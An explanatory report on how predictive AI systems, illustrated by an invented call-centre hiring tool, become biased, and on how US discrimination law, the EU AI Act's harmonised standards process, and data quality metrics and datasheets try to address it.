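# Technical standards and audits for fairness and data quality in AI systems

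## How AI systems become biased and how rules try to prevent it

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort job applications, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, banks to judge borrowers, and public authorities to decide which benefit claims to investigate. Most of these systems are predictive models. A developer collects records of past cases and their outcomes, has a computer find patterns that go with those outcomes, and applies the patterns to new people. Such a system can treat groups unequally, for instance by rejecting capable women more often than capable men, even if nobody who built it intended that.

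Rules against bias in AI systems take several forms. Experts can agree on criteria for data and test results, and independent auditors can then check systems against them. A government can itself decide which data, uses or outputs to allow. Or the law can leave the design to the company and hold it responsible for discriminatory results. How well each approach works depends partly on where the unequal treatment comes from, and it can have many sources.

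### Where bias enters a hiring tool

In an invented example, a company that runs call centres gets far more applications than its recruiters can read, so it buys a screening tool from a software firm. The software firm is the *provider*, because it develops the system or puts it on the market. The call-centre company is the *deployer*, because it uses the system to make or support decisions. The provider builds the tool from the company's records of 5,000 past employees, each with an application form and a manager's rating after the first year. The model gives every new applicant a score from 0 to 100, and recruiters invite those who score 60 or more.

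The records cover only people the company hired. If its recruiters used to pass over older applicants, they include few older employees. Suppose the few older employees who excel have different credentials from the many younger ones who do. A model built on these records will then probably reward the younger employees' credentials and give little weight to the older employees', as Barocas and Selbst (2015) explained in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work. The dataset lacks *representativeness*, meaning that it does not closely match the people on whom the company will use the tool.

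Adding records of an underrepresented group can reduce bias caused by a lack of data, but it may not help if the model learns from biased human judgments. Suresh and Guttag (2019) illustrate this with two hypothetical engineers in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds photographs of women until they make up half the collection, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that rates few women as suitable job candidates. He adds data on many more women, but the results don't change because the model is trained to predict the biased ratings that people gave past candidates.

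Bias can enter through the *label*, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict. In a call centre, for example, the label might be the manager's rating of each employee. If managers gave disabled employees lower marks for equally good work, the model will reproduce those marks. Even if the ratings are fair, using them as the label is a choice. The company could instead have defined a good employee as one who stays for two years, or one who resolves the most calls, and each definition may favour different groups. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care and that researchers examined in 2019. It predicted future health spending. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably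 sicker than white patients with the same score. A label closer to medical need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The provider will probably leave sex and ethnicity out of the application data. This has a limited effect, because other variables can act as *proxies* for them, as a postcode can for ethnicity. Evolv, a firm whose software estimated which employees would soon leave, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. It dropped the variable because American neighbourhoods are often racially segregated, so distance can also track race. Other companies kept using it, according to Barocas and Selbst, who see no obvious way to decide how strong a link with a protected group has to be before a useful variable becomes unacceptable.

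A variable can also be too coarse. Employers weigh the reputation of an applicant's university heavily, though it may reveal little about skill. Members of some groups graduate from prestigious universities less often, so a model that relies on reputation overlooks capable people in those groups more often than in others. More detailed information would help, but unlike reputation, it costs money.

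Next, the provider fits the model by choosing the formula with the smallest average error over the training records. A group that supplies 5% of the records has a 5% weight in that average. If the model is wrong about 10% of the majority and 40% of this minority, the overall error is 11.5%. Halving the minority's error would lower the total to 10.5%, but so would cutting the majority's error from 10% to about 9%, which may well be easier. Even a perfectly representative sample can therefore produce a model that serves a small group badly, as Suresh and Guttag note. A single formula may also suit only part of the population. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a medical condition that can appear and progress differently in patients of different genders. If the provider tests the model on records with the same gaps, the test will probably miss these problems.

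The cut-off of 60 is also a decision. A higher cut-off rejects more unsuitable applicants but also more suitable ones. If the model underrates older applicants by a few points, a cut-off where many of them score will harm them far more than one where few do.

Finally, people use the score, and the evidence on how they use it is mixed. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five applicants for interview, over a total of 1,526 rounds. The résumés were of similar quality, and names and club memberships signalled race. Participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations, or recommendations that favoured neither group. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, up to 90% of the time.

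For each vacancy, recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, could look at a list of candidates recommended by an AI system or skip it and search the database by hand. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), co-written by a Jobindex employee, divides women's chance of selection by men's across 58,765 vacancies, so that 1 means parity. The ratio would have been 0.70 if the portal had contacted the top recommendations without a recruiter's involvement. It was 0.81 when recruiters skipped the list and 0.85 when they looked at it and then searched further. Recruiters decided for themselves when to look, so differences between the vacancies may explain part of the gap between 0.81 and 0.85. The ratios include everyone with a CV online, whatever their occupation, but men still had the advantage in 85% of job categories when compared only with women in the same category.

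The different settings may explain the contrast between the two studies. The Danish recruiters saw no names or photographs and could look for more candidates, while the participants in the experiment saw names, had four minutes per round and could choose only among the five candidates. Recruiters at Jobindex had seen names and photographs until 2021, however, and Kaya and Bogers suspect that the recommendation system learned bias from that period.

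### Counting the errors

To see how a tool treats different groups, an examiner compares its decisions with the truth. Each applicant falls into one of four boxes in a table called a *confusion matrix*, depending on whether the tool's decision was positive or negative and whether it was correct. "Positive" means only that the tool selected or flagged the person, which is welcome in hiring and unwelcome in a fraud check. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply to the call centre, and 40% of each group would do the job well. This share is the group's *base rate*.

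| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable and invited (true positive) | 192 | 88 | 280 |
| Unsuitable but invited (false positive) | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Suitable but turned down (false negative) | 48 | 72 | 120 |
| Unsuitable and turned down (true negative) | 306 | 224 | 530 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The tool turns down 72 of the 160 suitable women (45%) but only 48 of the 240 suitable men (20%), even though it is right about similar shares of women (78%) and men (83%) overall. Several other comparisons are possible with the same counts, and whether a tool looks fair can depend on which comparison is used.

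A real employer could not fill in the whole table, because it sees how the people it hires perform but hardly ever learns which rejected applicants would have done well. Jobindex knows even less. It has no record of whether the candidates it contacts get the job, and it trained its recommendation system on whether they responded positively to the recruiter's message.

### Statistical bias and discrimination

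In statistics, bias is a consistent error in one direction, whereas random errors balance out on average. A tool that overrated every applicant by ten points would be biased in this sense but would favour nobody. Conversely, commuting distance may predict resignations accurately, yet using it to select applicants may shut out people whom segregation has kept far from the workplace. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore treats the statistical definition as too narrow. It adds systemic bias, which comes from the ordinary practices of institutions, and human bias, which comes from the mental shortcuts of the people who build and use a system.

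US law makes a different distinction. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers two kinds of discrimination at work, which the law firm Ogletree distinguishes by intent. In *disparate treatment*, an employer intentionally treats someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. In *disparate impact*, a practice that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. If the call-centre company deducted points from women, that would be disparate treatment. If it scored commuting distance and so rejected more Black applicants, that could be disparate impact.

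A disparate impact case has three stages. The claimant shows that the practice affects a group disproportionately. The employer may answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by pointing to an alternative that discriminates less. For the first stage, US agencies have long used the *four-fifths rule*, which compares the share of each group that an employer selects. The invented tool invites 41% of men and 26% of women. The ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.63, and the agencies generally see a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Schwartz and colleagues point out that such group comparisons can miss a test that screens out an individual because of a disability, even where disabled people as a group do as well as others.

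This scheme deals poorly with proxies that predict accurately. Barocas and Selbst think a court may well accept a model that predicts a trait the job requires, however unequal the results. The two halves of the law also conflict, because a developer has to ignore the protected characteristic to avoid disparate treatment but take it into account to avoid disparate impact. Cofone calls this a paradox in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*.

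US policy on disparate impact is changing. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact violate the Constitution because they press employers to discriminate by race. Under the department's reading, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose, while a claimant must prove that the specific practice caused the unequal outcome and name an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on employee selection, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Disparate impact liability itself would survive, according to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026). In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows,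 a former chair of the EEOC, counts traditional civil rights law among the few tools that now exist for holding automated hiring to account.

### Standards, audits and the alternatives

A *technical standard* is a document in which a standards body sets out agreed criteria for making, measuring or checking something. It is voluntary unless a law makes it binding. Standards bodies also publish less binding guidance, such as the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027, which describes ways to measure bias in AI systems at every stage from data collection to use. In 2025, India's standards body proposed adopting the report unchanged, in a draft titled *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making*.

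For the call-centre tool, the criteria might include a minimum number of older employees in the records and a maximum gap between the shares of suitable men and women whom the tool turns down. The provider checks its data against the first criterion and runs a fairness test for the second. Because others may not trust results from the firm that sells the tool, an *independent audit* follows, in which someone who neither built the system nor uses it examines it against the stated criteria. These checks don't change the tool unless they lead to a consequence, such as a repair, a fine or withdrawal from the market.

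Under *direct control*, the state decides which data, uses or outputs to allow. It could forbid the call-centre company from scoring commuting distance, ban automated screening for certain jobs, or require the provider to get official approval before selling the tool. *Liability* leaves these choices to companies and lets people who suffer discrimination sue afterwards. For example, Workday, a maker of human resources software, must face claims in California that its AI tools unlawfully screened out applicants at other companies, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026). The ruling lets the case proceed but does not establish that Workday discriminated.

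In practice the approaches overlap. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of certain hiring tools by law, and a claimant in court may rely on the same statistics that an auditor would compute. The approaches still differ in who makes the decisive judgement: the experts who write the criteria and the auditors who apply them, a legislature or regulator, or a court after the harm has occurred. It remains unclear which approach reduces bias most, and whether the answer depends on the source of the bias, the quality of the available data and the power to act on the results of a check.

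## How a technical standard is written and gains legal force

A technical standard can be voluntary and still have legal effect, as it does under the European Union (EU) AI Act, in force since August 2024. The Act sets general requirements for providers of *high-risk* AI systems, which are systems that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Private standards organisations work out the technical detail at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU has divided the work this way since 1985, when it began to limit its product laws to "essential requirements", according to the Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman.

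### From legal requirement to harmonised standard

Hiring is one of the uses that make a system high-risk, so the call-centre company's screening tool falls under the Act. Article 10 requires the tool's provider to manage training and test data in a way that suits the tool's purpose, to look for possible sources of bias, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. It gives no figures for how many older employees the records should include, or for how large a gap between suitable men and suitable women is acceptable. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) describes this as outsourcing difficult questions of values to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical.

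The European Commission starts the process with a formal request. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, to write standards for the Act. The Commission's published answers on AI standards list ten areas, including data quality, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. For data, the Commission wanted procedures for detecting bias and "potential for proxy discrimination", the problem Evolv had with commuting distance. Because the request predated the Act's adoption, the Commission replaced it in June 2025 with one based on the final text.

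Experts write the drafts in a joint committee called JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. They come from companies, universities, public bodies and civil society, and join through a national standards body such as Germany's DIN. Seven Commission officials take part as observers. They explain the law and point out problems, but they do not vote or write the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the requirements and with how the standards fitted together.

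Once a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through the national bodies. Those bodies then normally vote on the revised text. The Commission assesses the approved standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A European standard that has gone through these steps is called a *harmonised standard*.

By late October 2026, only one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, had reached this stage. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, meaning a provider's procedures for developing, documenting and maintaining its AI systems. Its public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Lumenova AI (2025), a company that sells AI governance software. According to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and the Commission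 cited it on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first in a larger set of standards.

Citation gives a standard a *presumption of conformity*. If the screening tool's provider follows EN 18286, the authorities must presume that it meets the Act's matching requirements, and an authority that disagrees must prove otherwise. The provider may use its own procedures instead, but then it must show that they satisfy the law.

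The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. For EN 18286, these are the first paragraph of Article 17 and one sentence of Article 11, on technical documentation. The provider of the invented tool could follow every procedure, keep full records and be presumed to comply with both provisions, even if the tool rejected 45% of suitable women and 20% of suitable men. Other articles determine whether such a gap breaches the Act, and they have no harmonised standard yet.

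### Which systems need an outside check

For most uses that the Act lists as high-risk in its Annex III, such as hiring, judging borrowers or deciding on public benefits, providers assess for themselves whether their systems comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the only systems on that list that may need a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products, are biometric systems such as facial recognition. Article 43 of the Act lets providers assess even their own biometric systems if they have fully applied harmonised standards.

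AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through the assessment procedure set by that product's law. This often involves a notified body, but some product laws let manufacturers rely on harmonised standards instead, and the amended Act keeps that option.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit and benefits | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
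| Biometric systems | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

Under self-assessment, the firm that built the call-centre tool also judges it, and no independent audit is required before it goes on sale. National authorities can examine the tool afterwards, but EU countries have been late in setting up these authorities. A standard on bias could therefore matter a great deal for hiring tools, because it would specify what providers should check themselves.

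To test a tool for bias, a provider may need data on applicants' ethnicity or health, which EU data protection law normally bars it from using. A new Article 4a permits the use of such data where it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must secure the data, delete it after correcting the bias, and keep it from other parties. The last condition protects applicants, but it may make it hard to give an independent auditor the records needed for a thorough test. Article 4a extends the permission to deployers, so the call-centre company may run its own bias test on these terms, though the article doesn't require it to.

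### Missed deadlines and postponed duties

The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. In October 2025 they took exceptional measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote and deal with any comments in the next edition.

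A year later, every requested standard except EN 18286 was still in development. These include prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets, and prEN 18283, on managing bias ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Until they are ready, providers can use two weaker documents that CEN and CENELEC approved in 2024, a report on data governance and a specification on treating unwanted bias. Neither confers a presumption of conformity, and Davis and Schmidt observe that both avoid the contested questions of what bias is and how to correct it properly.

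The delay also led the EU to postpone most of the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and moved the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have started. The European Parliament and Council said they acted mainly because standards, other guidance and the national authorities were late. They expected that keeping the original date would raise compliance costs by more than they could justify.

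The Act doesn't require providers to use harmonised standards, so its duties could have applied without them, but in practice the pace of a private committee helped determine when the law took effect. Some systems may escape the duties for much longer. A provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements if it doesn't significantly change the design. For example, a firm could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years.

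Critics often call standards bodies slow, and JTC 21's record supports them, with more than five years between its founding and the first citation. Legislation isn't quick either. The AI Act took about three years from the Commission's proposal to publication, and it left the technical detail open. CEN and CENELEC describe their measures to speed up the work as a balance between timely delivery and the duty to include everyone and seek consensus. The measures have drawbacks, because a small group now writes the most delayed drafts, and objections from the enquiry may have to wait until after publication.

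The new dates leave little time for further delay. EN 18286 took almost a year to go from the start of its public enquiry to its citation. At the same pace, a bias standard would have to enter its enquiry by mid-December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before 2 December 2027. Skipping the vote would save some time, but providers also need time to rebuild and retest their systems once they know the final text.

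Article 41 of the Act allows the European Commission to bypass the standards bodies by adopting *common specifications*, technical requirements that it sets itself. The state would then make the decisive judgement instead of the committee, which would bring the system closer to direct control. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that it had no plans to adopt common specifications, though it could issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate.

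### Standards without a law behind them

Many AI standards have no legal effect of their own. For example, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard for managing AI within an organisation, in 2023. In the United States, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework the same year, also for voluntary use. Such documents gain force when someone with power over an AI provider requires the provider to follow them.

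A contract is one way to give a standard legal force. The call-centre company could refuse to buy the screening tool unless the software firm holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and could claim damages if the firm let the certificate lapse. A city buying software for its benefits office could make the certificate a condition for bidding. In court, a rejected applicant's lawyer might argue that a careful provider would have followed the NIST framework. The provider might cite the same framework in its defence, and the judge would decide how much weight it deserved.

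These routes can work without new legislation and across borders, but they protect applicants only indirectly. A rejected applicant is not a party to the contract between the two companies and usually can't enforce it. A small buyer may be unable to demand anything from a large provider. Under the European route, an authority can act against any provider that breaches the Act, whatever its customers have agreed to.

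Voluntary standards also tend to leave more to the organisation that adopts them. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the quality management standard for the AI Act because it defines risk differently and has a different purpose. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad for the organisation, while the Act is concerned with harm to people. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared the two texts in a webinar and pointed out that an organisation can choose which of the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 to apply, including those on data. Article 17 of the Act requires procedures for data management. It also requires procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, for which BSI found no counterpart in the international standard.

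### The dispute over who writes the rules

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards, and that the Commission should publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients.

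The Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of JTC 21. Its figure comes from a questionnaire that a group within the committee sent out in March 2025, and the results are on a platform that outsiders can't open. The Commission has no official statistics, and the list of members doesn't show their employers. Some of the independent experts may also be consultants with industry clients. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, since a company can pay an engineer to work on drafts for months while a charity may struggle to send anyone to meetings.

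The evidence that other interests take part is better. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC reports that it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the trade unions about €366,000 for all their standards work. But a 2025 Commission evaluation found that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

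The Commission also defends the role of industry on the grounds that companies understand the technology and will have to apply the standards. If JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups, AI providers could not take part. This is a fair argument for including companies, but not for keeping the public from knowing whom each expert works for.

Even a balanced committee would have to make judgements that are not technical. If its bias standard allowed a hiring tool's rejection rates for suitable men and suitable women to differ by ten percentage points, the committee would be deciding how much inequality an employer may accept. Davis and Schmidt see a dilemma, because a standards body arguably lacks the legitimacy to answer such questions on its own, but the groups involved may disagree too much to settle on an answer. They warn that the standards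 could be too vague to help much or too rigid for the many different uses of AI, though in July 2025 they thought there was still time to change course.

Supporters of the system point to the public institutions that contribute to it and oversee it. In a draft of the updated request, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to bring in expertise on fundamental rights. Equinet, a network of national equality bodies, takes part in the drafting. In *James Elliott* (2016), the EU Court of Justice stressed that the Commission must monitor the work on harmonised standards in detail. Once the Commission has cited a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

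These controls are weaker on questions of value than they look. The Commission accepts that it can't interfere in the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. Under its checklist for assessing standards, the text should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but it should also avoid interpreting the law. It is hard to write a standard on bias that meets both conditions. Capping the gap between groups at ten percentage points would be clear, but it would mean interpreting what the Act demands. Requiring providers to keep the gap "appropriate" avoids interpretation but leaves the choice to the provider, who, for a hiring tool, also assesses its own compliance.

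Outsiders have few ways to follow these choices as the committee makes them. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that cooperate in the work, and under their code of conduct, participants must not reveal who else attended or whom those attendees represent without consent. Drafts become available at the enquiry stage, often for a fee. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the German draft of EN 18286, lists a price from €149.80.

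The Court of Justice ruled in its *Public.Resource.Org* judgment of March 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. In the Commission's view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the right of access doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. The Commission also says that disclosing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. On this reading, a group that represents disabled applicants could demand to see the final bias standard, but it could influence the text only through the public enquiry or a seat on the committee.

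The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record accompanying the reply by the European Commission (2026). Two days later, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she still called for more openness about how these standards are developed. Her request came too late for EN 18286, but the committee still has to finish the standards on datasets and bias.

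## What data quality standards measure and whether better data reduces bias

Among JTC 21's unfinished standards, prEN 18284 deals most directly with the data used in AI systems. It is meant to help providers comply with Article 10 of the AI Act, which is based on the assumption that better data make AI systems fairer. Experiments support that assumption for some sources of bias. For others, a provider could improve all the usual data quality scores without reducing unequal treatment.

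### What Article 10 requires

A developer normally divides its records into three parts. The provider might use 3,500 of the call centre's 5,000 records as *training data*, from which the model learns, and 750 as *validation data*, to choose between versions of the model. The last 750 are *test data*, which play no part in building the model and so give a better estimate of how it will perform on new applicants. Article 10 covers all three parts. If a system follows hand-written rules instead of learning from data, the article applies only to the test data.

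The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the deployer will use the system, and take account of the place and setting of that use. Records from call centres in Dublin may therefore be inadequate for a tool that will screen applicants in Madrid. A provider may combine several datasets to meet these criteria.

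Article 10 also requires work that is hard to express as a score. Besides looking for bias, the provider must address where the data came from, how people cleaned and labelled them, and any gaps. It must also state its assumptions about what the data are meant to measure. For the call-centre tool, one assumption would be that a manager's rating after a year shows how well an employee does the job. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, adds that the labels too should be relevant and representative (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*).

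Words such as "sufficiently" leave Article 10 open to interpretation, and it sets no minimum figures, whereas China's rules on training data for generative AI do. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) breaks the article down into questions for developers of hiring systems, including whether the test data reflect realistic applicant pools and the region where employers will use the system, and how the developer measured representativeness statistically. These questions are sensible, but without a threshold it is hard to say which answers should count as failures.

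### Turning the criteria into measures

The ISO/IEC 5259 series is the main international attempt to quantify such criteria. Its second part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), lists 23 characteristics of data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that 14 of them also appear in a 2008 standard that was not designed for judging training data. The nine additions include relevance, representativeness, balance and diversity. CEN and CENELEC adopted the text unchanged as a European standard in May 2025. The Commission has not cited it, so it gives no presumption of conformity.

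Most of the measures are simple ratios, according to Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*:

X = A / B

A is the number of items that meet a requirement, and B is the number to which the requirement applies. If 4,600 of the 5,000 employee records have no empty field, the completeness of the data is 4,600 / 5,000 = 0.92. The table applies similar measures to the invented records. The ISO term for correctness is "accuracy".

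| Criterion | Possible measure | Score | Problem that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Records with no empty field | 0.92 | No records of rejected applicants |
| Correctness | Ratings that are a whole number from 1 to 5 | 0.99 | Managers rated disabled employees too low |
| Relevance | Fields that an expert considers related to the job | 0.90 | A job-related field acts as a proxy |
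| Representativeness | Overlap between the ages of employees and applicants | 0.82 | Too few older employees to learn from |

The ratios look more objective than they are, because somebody first has to decide what counts as meeting the requirement. The ISO formula for one kind of accuracy divides the number of accurate values by the number of values that should be accurate, but gives no rule for deciding which are. Jung and colleagues say practitioners hardly use the measures because of such gaps. They sorted the measures into those that software can compute from the data alone, those that also need clean reference data or a setting chosen by an expert, and those that require human judgement each time. They put completeness of records in the first category, relevance in the second and representativeness in the third. Representativeness makes sense there because no program can work out from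 5,000 employee records which population they should resemble, or in which respects.

An experiment by the same team shows that a measure of accuracy can miss errors. The team took a benchmark table of hospital data with 1,000 rows and corrupted half the entries in the affected columns. One measure checked whether each value was among those found in clean data. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.49 when the corrupted entries contained typing errors, but by only 0.004 when the team swapped in other valid values from the same column. A second measure, which used a language model to judge whether each value fitted the rest of its row, fell by 0.57 after the swaps. A manager who gives a disabled employee a 2 for work that deserved a 4 has also entered a valid but wrong value. The second kind of check might not catch this either, unless something else in the record showed how good the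 work was.

The vocabulary is also unsettled. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that papers often don't make clear which definition of diversity they use. The word can refer to the variety of the content, the people the data describe, or the backgrounds of the people who labelled the data. Two providers could therefore both report diverse data and mean different things.

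A planned European standard, prEN 18284, could settle some of this. According to its abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it will provide metrics and a methodology for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), a set of slides by the head of the working group, includes an outline of the draft from June 2025. The draft then had separate chapters on raw data and on annotations, which include labels. Both chapters referred to the companion standard, prEN 18283, for methods of removing bias. In the outline of that standard, the section on measures of bias had the note "help welcomed".

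Work on prEN 18284 began in September 2024, according to DIN. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that experts reviewed it at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026 and aimed to send it to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that the bias standard has since opened for public comment, in October. If the bias standard takes as long as EN 18286, the Commission could cite it in about October 2027, only weeks before the duties for hiring tools begin. CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), one of the two weaker documents available to providers, gives an overview of how Article 10 relates to existing standards such as ISO/IEC 5259-2.

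### Matching the population is not enough

Suppose 60% of applicants to the call centre are under 35, 30% are between 35 and 49, and 10% are 50 or older. The company's employee records have a different mix, with only 100 people in the oldest group. One way to measure the match is to take the smaller of the two shares for each age group and add them up. This gives 60% + 20% + 2% = 82%, the overlap of 0.82 in the table above.

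The provider can easily get a perfect score by discarding records of younger employees until the shares match:

| Age group | Share of applicants | Original records | Records after trimming | Margin of error after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 60% | 3,900 (78%) | 600 (60%) | ±3.9 points |
| 35 to 49 | 30% | 1,000 (20%) | 300 (30%) | ±5.5 points |
| 50 or older | 10% | 100 (2%) | 100 (10%) | ±9.6 points |

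The last column shows the margin of error when the records are used to estimate a simple fact, such as the share of each group who do the job well. If the true share is 40%, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / n), where n is the number of records. Trimming doesn't change the margin for the oldest group, which still has 100 people, but it raises the margin for the youngest group from 1.5 to 3.9 points. The trimmed dataset is perfectly representative by age but contains less information than the original.

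A model also has to learn which characteristics go with good work within each group, and dividing a group by characteristic soon leaves very few records. If ten of the 100 older employees returned to work after a career break, the margin of error for those ten is about 30 percentage points, too wide to tell reliably whether 10% or 70% of such people do well. Combining characteristics also leaves few records per group. Three age groups, two sexes, five ethnic groups and the presence or absence of a disability make 60 combinations, so even 5,000 records spread evenly would provide only about 83 for each.

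The provider could give each older employee five times the normal weight instead of discarding records. Amsterdam tried a related form of reweighting in its welfare screening model. This would make the model's errors on older people count for more, which may help, but it would add no new people. The provider needs 600 older employees, 500 more than it has, to learn about the oldest group as precisely as the trimmed data allow for the youngest. It may have to overrepresent a very small group on purpose. If one applicant in 200 is deaf, a representative set of 5,000 records has 25 deaf people. Collecting several hundred more would probably improve the model for deaf applicants, but it would lower the overlap score.

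A useful standard would therefore require the number of cases in each group as well as the group's share. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for medical AI, includes dataset size as one aspect of representativeness, but measures it by the total number of records. The call centre's data have another weakness that counts by group would not fix, because they describe people the centre hired, while the tool will be used to judge people who apply.

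### What a datasheet can prove

Anyone who knew how the records came about would easily see some of these weaknesses. A *datasheet* is a document that accompanies a dataset and gives this history. Gebru and colleagues proposed the idea in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), taking it from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet describing their characteristics and recommended use. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, which uses it suits, and who maintains it.

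An honest datasheet for the call centre would record that all 5,000 people were employees, that 100 of them were 50 or older, and that managers gave the ratings without common guidelines. A buyer could see from this, before using the tool, that the data provide little information about older applicants. An auditor could check these statements against the records. If one were false, the datasheet would at least show what the provider had claimed and when.

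A datasheet, though, is the provider's account of its own data. It can't prove that this account is true, that the data suit the purpose, or that the resulting model treats groups equally. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) separates these matters in its list of checks for assessors. One check, classed as a control, is whether datasheets on the data's origin and composition are accessible. Another, classed as a test, is whether anyone has examined the data for gaps in representation. The call centre's provider could pass the first check with a datasheet that openly describes a poor dataset.

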